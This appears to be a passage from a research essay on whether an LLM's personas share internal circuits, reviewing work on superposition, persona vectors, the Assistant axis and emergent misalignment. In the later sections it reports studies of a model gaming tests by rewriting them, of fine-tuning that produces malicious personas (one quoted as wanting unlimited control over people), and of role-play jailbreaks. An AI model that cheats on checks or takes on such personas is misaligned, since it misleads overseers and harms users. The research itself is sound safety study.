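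A better reason to expect sharing is that a shared circuit gets more training data. Suppose the training text contains a million algebra problems, spread evenly over the 10,000 characters. A circuit that all the characters share would be trained on all million problems, while a circuit used by only one character would be trained on 100.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested DEMix, an older design that gives each subject area its own blocks and has no common core. DEMix performed poorly when some subjects had much less text than others. The researchers explain that each block had to learn the basics of language from its own limited data.

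### Fitting many features into one layer

A network can use the same weight for several purposes, although the table treats each weight as serving only one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition, in which a layer with n dimensions represents many more than n features. This is possible because features are directions, and directions don't have to be at right angles. For example, two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120° apart. Fully activating one then produces a false reading of −0.5 on each of the others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

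Wide layers have much more room for features. Two random directions in a layer with m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.016 when m = 4,096. If 100 other features are active, their overlaps partly cancel, and the total false reading is typically about √(100/4,096) = 0.16. Making the layer four times as wide would halve that total.

Separate copies of an ability for each character would do badly in this competition for space. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), frequent features get strong, nearly perpendicular directions, while rarer ones are weaker and overlap more. The model has room for roughly m²/2 strong features, or 8.4 million when m = 4,096. If algebra used 1,000 features, one shared set would fit easily. But separate sets for 10,000 characters would need 10 million features, and each set would be active only one ten-thousandth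 as often as the shared one, so most characters' algebra would be weak and noisy.

Interference can also favor separate machinery for different characters. If the direction for "pirate" overlaps slightly with a feature for carrying a digit, playing a pirate will disturb the model's addition. Training could lessen this by reducing the overlap, or by giving the pirate different features for carrying.

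It isn't clear how much this matters in large models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the measurements linking interference to performance in real language models cover only the final part of the network, which turns activations into words. They don't establish that interference limits the rest.

### When separate weights would help

For each example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight. Gradients from different characters can conflict. If a chess master's text pushes a weight up by 3 and a novice's text pushes it down by 3, the weight doesn't move and the network learns neither style of play. Giving each character separate weights would solve this. In tests on classifying English text, *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) found that accuracy improved when examples with compatible gradients went to the same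 experts, which are parts of the network with their own weights.

A chess master and a novice disagree about which move to make, but they agree about how a knight moves. Training on conflicts like this could push a network to separate the last step, where it chooses the move, and a small gate there would be enough. Jiao and colleagues found roughly this in Maia-2, where the novice and expert settings produced similar information about the board.

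A network with spare capacity has room for duplicate circuits, and a very frequent character such as the Assistant appears in enough text to train one of its own. But neither condition pushes training to build a second copy if a shared circuit already works well.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts at a task, could do more to separate the characters' machinery, because nearly all of the attempts are in the Assistant's voice. If the model learns a new proof technique this way, the new circuit might rely on a feature that is active whenever the Assistant speaks. That reliance would cause no errors during training, so training would not correct it, but the circuit might fail when the model plays a pirate.

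Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit with this kind of dependence in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate "can't answer" features, which make the model decline by default. When the question is about someone the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress these features and the model answers. This circuit controls whether the model answers, and it isn't a skill like proving theorems. A proof technique that depended on the Assistant format in the same way would be gated, though it would seem to belong to the Assistant, because activating the Assistant features should make it available to the pirate.

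### Sharing across languages

Researchers have measured sharing between languages in more detail than sharing between characters. The comparison is useful because a model could store a separate copy of its knowledge for each language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 were among the most influential features for every prompt, so the circuits for the three languages overlapped a lot but weren't identical.

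The researchers' interventions are stronger evidence. In each language, they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the correct language. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning. The synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the circuit.

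To see how general this was, they compared the features active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on their translations. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 features and 50 are shared, the overlap is 50/150, or a third. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, and the middle layers had the most overlap.

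Sharing also increased with model size. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially clear for pairs with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese. If a shortage of weights were the main reason for sharing, the larger model should have shared less, because it had more room for separate copies. The result fits the data argument better, although the comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than size.

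Sharing doesn't seem to require one dominant language either. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different proportions of English and found shared circuits even when no language dominated. Features in the final layers determined the output language, and changing a small set of them switched it. However, *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) describes mixture-of-experts models in which different languages use different experts.

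Training should be more likely to produce separate copies of a model's machinery for languages than for most characters, because a model handles only dozens of major languages and trains on a lot of text in each. Models still share a lot across languages, which makes it less plausible that they store separate algebra for a pirate and a ten-year-old. But languages are weak evidence about gating, because a French answer should usually have the same content as an English one, whereas a kindergartener's answer often shouldn't match a professor's.

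Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses arithmetic across very different kinds of writing. Lindsey and colleagues found that one feature, which adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, was active in plain sums, tables of astronomical measurements, a table of business costs and lists of academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

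Astronomers, accountants and chemists write these kinds of text, so this is fairly direct evidence that different authors share a skill. But the experiment didn't keep the sum fixed and change only the character, and none of these authors was supposed to be bad at arithmetic.

### What post-training adds

If the Assistant had much machinery of its own, we might expect post-training to create many new features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for such features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for two models. Each feature has a direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If the direction in the base model has almost no length, the feature is probably specific to the chat model.

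Of 73,728 features, 134 met this test, or about 0.2%. This is the source of the "under 1%" figure that Marks and colleagues cite. An older version of the method had found 3,176, but about two-thirds of those were also present in the base model. About 85% of the 73,728 features had directions of similar length in the two models, and most of the rest were stronger in one than in the other, so the low figure doesn't mean that the other 99.8% were the same in both.

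The new features mostly concern how to behave in a conversation. They respond to harmful requests, false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, or instructions to summarise something. About 40% activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. None of the examples Minder and colleagues describe represents a skill like algebra.

A small number of features can still have a large effect. Minder and colleagues took the roughly 2% of features that were most specific to the chat model, added them to the base model's activations, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This closed half of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first few words of a reply. Over whole replies, the crosscoder missed at least as much of the difference as it captured.

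They also compared two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, one of which had received extended reinforcement learning. They found no features specific to the version with more training, and none specific to a medical version of Gemma. This is some evidence that heavy training on one character doesn't build separate machinery, but both starting models were already post-trained.

Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of fairly small models, and their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different situations. A new skill could also consist of new connections between old features, and counting features would miss most of that change. Refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to be partly like this. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pre-training produced features for many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connected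 them to a general "harmful request" feature.

Other evidence suggests that post-training leaves much of the base model in place. Marks and colleagues cite work that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file, much as a base model would.

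Neither result settles whether post-training adds skills or only draws out existing ones, and the direct tests that Marks and colleagues cite, on encryption schemes and chess puzzles, give conflicting results. Post-training probably does both, in a balance that depends on the amount of training and how unfamiliar the task is. The best place to look for a skill that only the Assistant can use is a task that is rare in ordinary text but that developers have trained the model on heavily.

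### Forcing a skill into chosen weights

Normally, each training example can change any weight that affected the model's output. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which weights learn from which examples. In its simplest form, for weight i and example x:

*change in weight i = −(learning rate) × mᵢ(x) × gradientᵢ(x)*

Setting the mask mᵢ(x) to 1 lets example x update weight i as usual, and setting it to 0 stops the example from changing that weight. The whole network can still help produce the output.

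Cloud and colleagues used this to confine what a model learned from predicting "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Raising that number made the model write about California. The number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California". They call this absorption. Once part of the network specialises in something, the model tends to use that part for related text, which trains it further.

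In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer for Spanish. Setting those parts to zero removed most of the model's Spanish and left its English largely intact. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, so it could train any weight. The weights outside the reserved parts still learned only as much Spanish from that text as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. This leakage was smaller in larger models.

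Absorption could lead characters to share circuits or to develop separate ones. If pre-training builds a shared algebra circuit first, each new character's algebra will tend to use and strengthen it. But if something gives the Assistant its own algebra circuit early on, later Assistant text will tend to strengthen that circuit instead.

When Shilov and colleagues confined a Wikipedia-trained model's knowledge of biology to separate weights, the model needed 5–6% more computation to learn everything else equally well. Roland and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by combining a shared core with small removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module took away most of what the model had learned specifically about that subject. They tested models of up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic collaborated on the work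 but has not used the method in its production models.

Their earlier test on children's stories shows how much the modules relied on the core. After they removed the module for a topic, the model still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training. The core had learned general language from all the other stories. Characters with machinery of their own would probably also share a large base, with private additions for each character.

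Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, separated a model's tendency to cheat from its skill at solving puzzles. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model also had to return the test that checked its answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. They added two equal sets of neurons to the model. When a monitor detected cheating, only one of the sets learned from that answer. The model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles during training. After the researchers removed that set, the model almost never cheated and solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, so its skill had survived without the weights that produced the cheating.

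Ward and colleagues ran a control in which both sets of neurons learned from every answer. When they removed one set, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the cheating hadn't collected in one set on its own, even though there was room for it. But nothing in the control's training distinguished the two sets, so the result doesn't rule out separation under conditions that favour it. Roland and colleagues cite other attempts to get separate modules without labels, which didn't reliably divide a network by subject or task. They also warn that when two capabilities overlap heavily, a clean separation may be impossible with any method.

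None of these experiments separated two characters who needed the same skill. Researchers could do this by routing a pirate's algebra to one module and the Assistant's to another, then measuring how much extra training the model needed to match a model with shared weights. If the data argument is right, the extra training should be greater for the character with less text.

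## What changes when a character trait is turned up inside the model

Researchers can also turn one character trait up or down in a finished model while it runs and check whether the model's test scores change. The shared view predicts that the scores will stay level, while the gated view predicts that adjusting some traits will change them.

### Making a persona vector

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard method for making a trait vector in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and *PERSONA* describes it step by step. Suppose the trait is "outgoing". A language model first writes five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes 40 questions whose answers could reveal the trait, 20 for making the vector and 20 for testing it. The model under study answers the first 20 questions under all ten instructions,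 giving 100 outgoing replies and 100 reserved ones.

For each reply, the researchers average the activations at one layer over all of the reply's tokens. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the last step as a difference between two means:

*v = average over the outgoing replies − average over the reserved replies*

If a layer had only two activations, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the persona vector would be (4, 0). To apply it, researchers add a multiple of it to the state h at that layer while the model writes:

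*h becomes h + αv*

With α = 0.5, a state of (1, 3) becomes (3, 3). A negative α suppresses the trait. Researchers have used the same kind of operation on a "toxic persona" feature and on models playing strategic games.

Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so the subject matter mostly cancels out, but any other difference stays in the vector. If the outgoing replies are longer, for example, the vector will partly represent length. A vector for "kindergartener" would probably include a tendency to give wrong answers as well as a childish tone, so it wouldn't be surprising if adding it lowered accuracy.

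The recipe also needs a model that will write examples of the trait. Zeng and colleagues couldn't make an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because it refused to write the evil examples. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model did work when they added it to the original.

### How far traits move

A second language model usually rates how strongly each reply expresses the trait, from 0 to 100. These are some of the ratings in *PERSONA*:

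| Trait | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Careless | 3 | 84 | 96 |
| Nervous | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Dependable | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Self-interested | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The model was already about as dependable as the scale allows, and it resisted becoming self-interested, which *PERSONA* attributes to safety training.

Zeng and colleagues found similar limits when they tested 53 traits in gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. Nine of the traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, describe an agent carrying out a task. Both models already showed all nine strongly, and steering raised the ratings for these traits by only 2 to 4 points on average, compared with 11 to 21 points for general personality traits. Researchers can therefore learn least about the traits closest to competence by turning them up. They might learn more by turning them down, although rating how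 resourceful a reply sounds doesn't measure whether the plan would work.

A vector that works in one setting may also do little in another. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then looked for vectors that predicted the characters' scores on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Adding a vector reliably changed which statements the model chose to describe itself, but it had little influence on open-ended writing, and other information in the prompt could override it. If test scores stay steady under steering, researchers should therefore check that the trait was present while the model took the test.

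Frising and Balcells got gibberish when α went above 0.4, while other researchers use values of 4 or more. These values aren't comparable, because the vectors differ in length and researchers add them at different places. But with every method, the text becomes incoherent at some strength. Part of the reason may be that directions overlap, so a long vector also affects features unrelated to the trait. With the typical overlap of 0.016 worked out earlier, a vector of length 50 would shift the reading on an unrelated feature by about 0.8, and one of length 200 by about 3. At some point these false readings would overwhelm the ones a calculation depends on, whichever trait the vector represents.

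### General knowledge under steering

*Persona Vectors* concentrated on three undesirable traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information). It focused mainly on subtracting the vectors, according to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). Izawa and colleagues both added and subtracted vectors in the same two models, and they included three more characters: humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically helpless. They tracked accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

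MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5% for every character except hallucination. It stayed level even at strengths where the model's ordinary writing had become incoherent. A model in that state has lost some of its abilities, so MMLU must not measure all of them, and the stable scores are weaker support for shared machinery than they first appear.

One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. Izawa and colleagues added the vector only while the model was writing its reply. If they did the same on MMLU, the model processed each question without the vector and then had little to write with it. Errors can build up much more over an essay or a long proof.

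The hallucination exception makes sense because researchers build that vector from replies that contain false information. In the Qwen model, they also added the vector at layer 16 instead of layer 20, so it affected more layers.

Izawa and colleagues also found that, in each model, three attention heads in one layer contributed most to all six persona vectors. Steering only those heads brought out the traits with much less incoherence than steering the whole residual stream, so some of the damage in ordinary steering experiments comes from the method, not the character. The result also suggests that an evil character and a humorous one rely on some of the same parts of the model for their style, but it doesn't show which parts they use for reasoning.

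Another approach, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If developers have to train a model on data that would make it sycophantic, adding the sycophancy vector during training reduces the pressure on the weights to change in that direction. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and Arditi recommended this method in a follow-up because it preserves MMLU accuracy.

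Tang and colleagues tested this on the same two models and a larger Qwen model, using 13 steering strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across strengths for any given trait. In the Llama model, the strongest setting cut the sycophancy produced by fine-tuning from at least 89% to 28%. So two versions of the model with very different levels of sycophancy had about the same knowledge. But the vector was absent during the MMLU test, so the scores reflect what training did to the weights. They don't show how a model performs while it is being steered toward a character.

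In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct's abilities while using a vector to push it towards the high or low end of each Big Five trait. MMLU accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.5 points, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, by between −6 and +2. They report using 500 ARC questions, but every ARC score is an even whole number. That would be unlikely with 500 questions, each worth 0.2 points, but expected with 50, each worth two. If they used 50, a six-point drop would mean only three more wrong answers. The results rule out a collapse in ability, but they are too coarse to detect a small effect of any one trait.

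*PERSONA* also reports steady MMLU scores, but its system adjusts the amount of steering for each prompt and applied almost none on MMLU.

### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 replies. A second model filtered out replies in which the model didn't play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role.

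Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among hundreds of role vectors. The first direction was very similar in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, with the default Assistant near the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles, and this axis pointed in much the same direction as the first.

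In ordinary chat replies, the directions that separate characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and grammar. We would expect this if characters were a fairly small adjustment to a common process. However, a small difference in activations can still greatly change what a network does.

The earlier finding that base models already have this axis comes from two tests by Lu and colleagues. First, they ran the chat model's replies through Gemma's base model and found almost the same main directions. Second, they added the chat models' axis to two base models and had the models complete sentences such as "My job is to". The base models then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and similar professionals, and less often as having a religious purpose.

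Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it take its roles more literally. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, but with some steering it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether steering made Qwen better or worse at debugging.

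They did measure abilities when they kept models near the Assistant. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value τ for how far the state points along the axis:

*h becomes h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)*

Here v has length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position on the axis. If τ is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3v and moves the state to 10. If the position is already 12, nothing changes.

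Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that ask the model to play a harmful character. Scores stayed about the same on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved them. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold after trying many combinations and seeing which did well on these same measures, so the results may slightly overstate how well capping works. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also reports that thresholds set using English text don't transfer to other languages.

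The model took these tests as the Assistant, which is the more serious limit on what they can show about shared machinery. The chosen threshold was close to the Assistant's average position, so the cap probably made only small changes when the model answered an ordinary exam question. The result shows that developers can hold a model near its default character without making that character less able, but not how able the model would be when playing another character, such as a ghost or a criminal.

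Those characters are hard to test because the task itself can move the model back toward the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. Coding questions and practical requests kept it near the Assistant, while emotional conversations and questions about its own nature moved it away. In one conversation, Qwen began as an information broker who helps with insider trading. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it had returned to the Assistant's normal range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. If a researcher tells a model to be a criminal and then gives it an algebra exam, the model may answer as the Assistant instead.

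### Changing neurons linked to personality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Persona Vectors*, found the largest reported effects of traits on skill in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They changed individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks instead of adding a direction. For each Big Five trait, they identified one set of neurons that was active more often in text high in the trait and another that was active more often in text low in it. To make a model more extraverted, they boosted the first set and suppressed the second, and they did the opposite to make it less extraverted.

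This gave ten conditions, each tested on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every condition raised the average score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. Every condition also lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, in all four models. Low extraversion lowered it the most, from an average of 62% without steering to about 22%, a drop of 39.5 points.

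Raising extraversion and lowering it both made the models reason worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that personality changes how the models reason, but the result looks more like the effect of disturbing many neurons at once. If extraversion controlled access to the reasoning machinery, raising and lowering it should have had opposite effects, or at least one of them should have done no harm.

The two ends of a trait didn't do equal damage, however. Suppose that steering in either direction costs g points through general disturbance, and that the trait itself adds s points at the high end and removes s at the low end:

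*change at the high end = −g + s*

*change at the low end = −g − s*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2s. Averaged over all the models and tests, high openness scored 11.2 points above low openness, so s would be about 5.6. It would be about 5.2 for extraversion and about −0.9 for neuroticism. If both directions disturb the network equally, general disturbance alone doesn't explain these gaps.

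One explanation is that the models learned from text in which curious characters reason well and incurious ones reason badly. Chen and colleagues report that in 14 of 19 comparisons, the end of the trait that scored better was the one research on people would predict. A model that copied this pattern would suppress some of its ability for certain characters, which is a form of gating. Another explanation is that the neurons for low openness matter more for reasoning, or that there are more of them. Either would make the equation's assumption of equal disturbance wrong.

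A simple control would be to change the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by similar amounts and measure the drop in accuracy. If accuracy fell as much as it did with the personality changes, there would be little reason to attribute the drop to personality. Chen and colleagues report no such control. They compared each steered run with an unsteered one on identical questions and attributed the whole difference to the personality, but this comparison can't separate the personality's effects from the side effects of changing the neurons.

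The gains in instruction-following raise a similar doubt. It would be strange if carelessness and conscientiousness both made a model better at following instructions. Perhaps all ten conditions changed something incidental, such as the length or format of replies, that had lowered the unsteered models' scores.

The effect on reasoning also depended on model size. Among five Qwen2.5 models, it was largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effect on instruction-following remained. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models reason more robustly, though larger models may also just tolerate damage better. The large drops may not occur in today's most capable models, which are far bigger.

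Chen and colleagues also tried choosing personalities question by question. For each new question, they found a similar one, listed the personalities that had answered it correctly, and counted a success if at least one of them could answer the new question. By this measure, accuracy on a set of reasoning puzzles was 79%, compared with 54% for the best single setting. But varied answers can raise this score even when none of the characters knows the answer. If five characters guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76). The higher accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that different characters have different skills.

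### Trained and prompted personalities

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, got a very different result by training the personality into the model. They used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and two opposed preferences from the Myers-Briggs personality test. A "Thinking" character decides by logic and consistency, and a "Feeling" character by empathy and personal values. For each preference, they trained a version of each model on about 12,000 pairs of replies, rewarding the reply that fitted the character. They also produced the same characters with a short instruction instead of training.

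The trained versions kept their abilities. Across three tests, 22 of 24 changes in accuracy were smaller than 1.2 points, and the largest was a drop of 2.25 points. Four of the 24 deserve little weight, because the Qwen models scored only 12% and 16% on school mathematics before training. Chen and colleagues measured 82% for the larger of these models on the same test, so the prompts or the scoring were probably faulty. Without those four, 18 of 20 changes were still smaller than 1.2 points.

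The instructions did more harm. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, both characters lowered accuracy in all three models that Liu and colleagues tested this way. The largest drop was 5.65 percentage points, or 113 of the 2,000 questions.

| How the character was produced | "Feeling" answers from Feeling characters | "Feeling" answers from Thinking characters | Change on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
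| Training | 54% to 83% | 30% to 41% | −0.05 to −0.85 points |
| Instruction | 87% to 96% | 2% to 9% | −0.85 to −5.65 points |

The instructions also moved the models' answers on a personality questionnaire much further toward the intended character than the training did, so a stronger personality may lower accuracy more. But opposite personalities again had the same effect on accuracy, so the instruction may just have distracted the models from the question. Testing an equally long instruction about something irrelevant would show how much of the drop came from the characters.

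The trained personalities were more than superficial, despite the weaker questionnaire results. In conversations about film recommendations, the Feeling version of one small Llama model asked for more information 75% of the time, compared with 6% for the Thinking version. Their scores differed by less than half a point on ARC-Easy and by about four points on a reading test. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a large change in character with little change in measured skill.

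Liu and colleagues also found a task where personality did affect accuracy. Models had to classify indirect replies, such as "I'd rather just go to bed", as yes, no or something less definite. The Feeling version of the same Llama model labelled 72% of the replies unclear, compared with 3% for the Thinking version. In all four models, the Thinking version scored better than the untrained model. Both versions may have interpreted the replies equally well and differed only in how readily they gave a definite answer, so a character's score can change even if the machinery for understanding language does not.

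Each character was a separately trained copy of a model, with slightly different weights. The experiment shows that training can change a model's personality without damaging its skills. Researchers would still have to look at a single set of weights to learn whether two characters in one network share a skill.

### Stable accuracy and shared circuits

If accuracy stays level while a trait clearly changes, that is evidence against the hypothesis that the trait, at that strength, blocks access to the skills the test measures. It is much weaker evidence against separate machinery. In the notation used earlier, A(p₁, t) ≈ A(p₂, t) would also hold if two characters had separate algebra circuits that worked equally well. To distinguish shared from separate machinery, researchers need D, the drop in accuracy when they remove a particular part of the model.

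Gradual steering provides weak evidence about whether characters share circuits. If the Assistant and a villain had separate circuits and α moved the model from one to the other, accuracy should dip at intermediate values, where neither circuit might be fully active. A smooth transition with no dip would fit better with a single circuit that works throughout, although the model could also switch between two circuits without losing accuracy. The test would be more informative on long problems than on MMLU, where even incoherent models do well.

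The layer where researchers add the vector also matters. At any given token, a vector added at layer 20 can't affect the first 19 layers. If those layers have already done the necessary recall or arithmetic, the score will stay the same, however the trait would have affected them. A character described in the prompt can influence the model from the earliest layers. A villain vector and an instruction to be a villain could therefore produce similar prose but affect the model's skills differently.

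A stronger experiment would combine steering with ablation. Researchers would remove a part of the model specific to algebra, once with the villain vector and once without it. They would use long problems and check that the replies stayed in character. If the villain and the Assistant lost the same amount of accuracy, that would be direct evidence that they used the same part. None of the steering experiments described here did this.

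## Features that switch misaligned behaviour on

Emergent misalignment occurs when ordinary training strengthens a trait that nobody asked for, unlike steering experiments, where researchers choose the trait. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the model responded to what the code implied about its author.

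### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects like health, law and car maintenance. They then ranked the features by how much their activity on 44 test prompts had increased after fine-tuning.

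The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each, they found the highest steering strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features with strong effects.

The strongest of these features is called "toxic persona". In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as wartime airmen joking about firing on mansions. It is also active on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. When a jailbreak of this type is paired with one of another type, the feature is more active on the role-playing one in about 93% of pairs.

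Turning the feature up made the original GPT-4o write like a comically evil character. One reply included a wish for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Turning the feature down in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature's activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

To see why training might activate this feature, Wang and colleagues turned it up in the original model and measured how well the model predicted the training replies. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Turning up one existing feature is therefore a quick way to fit the incorrect advice. Marks and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the model towards a type of character it had already learned.

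Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. This suggests that the evil character could still use the model's knowledge, at least on these questions.

The evil character was also partly separable from the habit of writing insecure code. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all its misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer retraining, the model given health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one given secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that such quick recoveries in its own experiments were largely an effect of reply length. Nadaf attributes this to the safe replies written for those experiments, so it may not apply to the OpenAI result.

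### Similar switches in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. The researchers then used about 30 candidate features per model to steer versions trained on good advice, and a fifth of the features produced misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature that normally responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" mode raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%.

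As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with randomly chosen features that had also become more active. The average rate was at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for the features they selected by meaning. They report these figures only for the three smaller models, so the 62% result has no published control of this kind.

When the researchers ran a million web documents through the models, the harmful features were most active on descriptions of villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic or cynical writing. Fine-tuning had also weakened features connected with being an assistant. Strengthening one of these features in Llama cut misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. One of the researchers' interpretations is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role.

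Nadaf gives more direct evidence that the switch exists before the harmful training. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf found four directions along which the activations differed. On a scale where identical sets score 1, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

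Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. With the directions added to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned, and at least 98% were still coherent.

Removing the directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in its training data. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have taken away the model's ability to represent any character, good or bad. The original model had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the directions came from pre-training.

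### Do different fine-tunes use the same switch?

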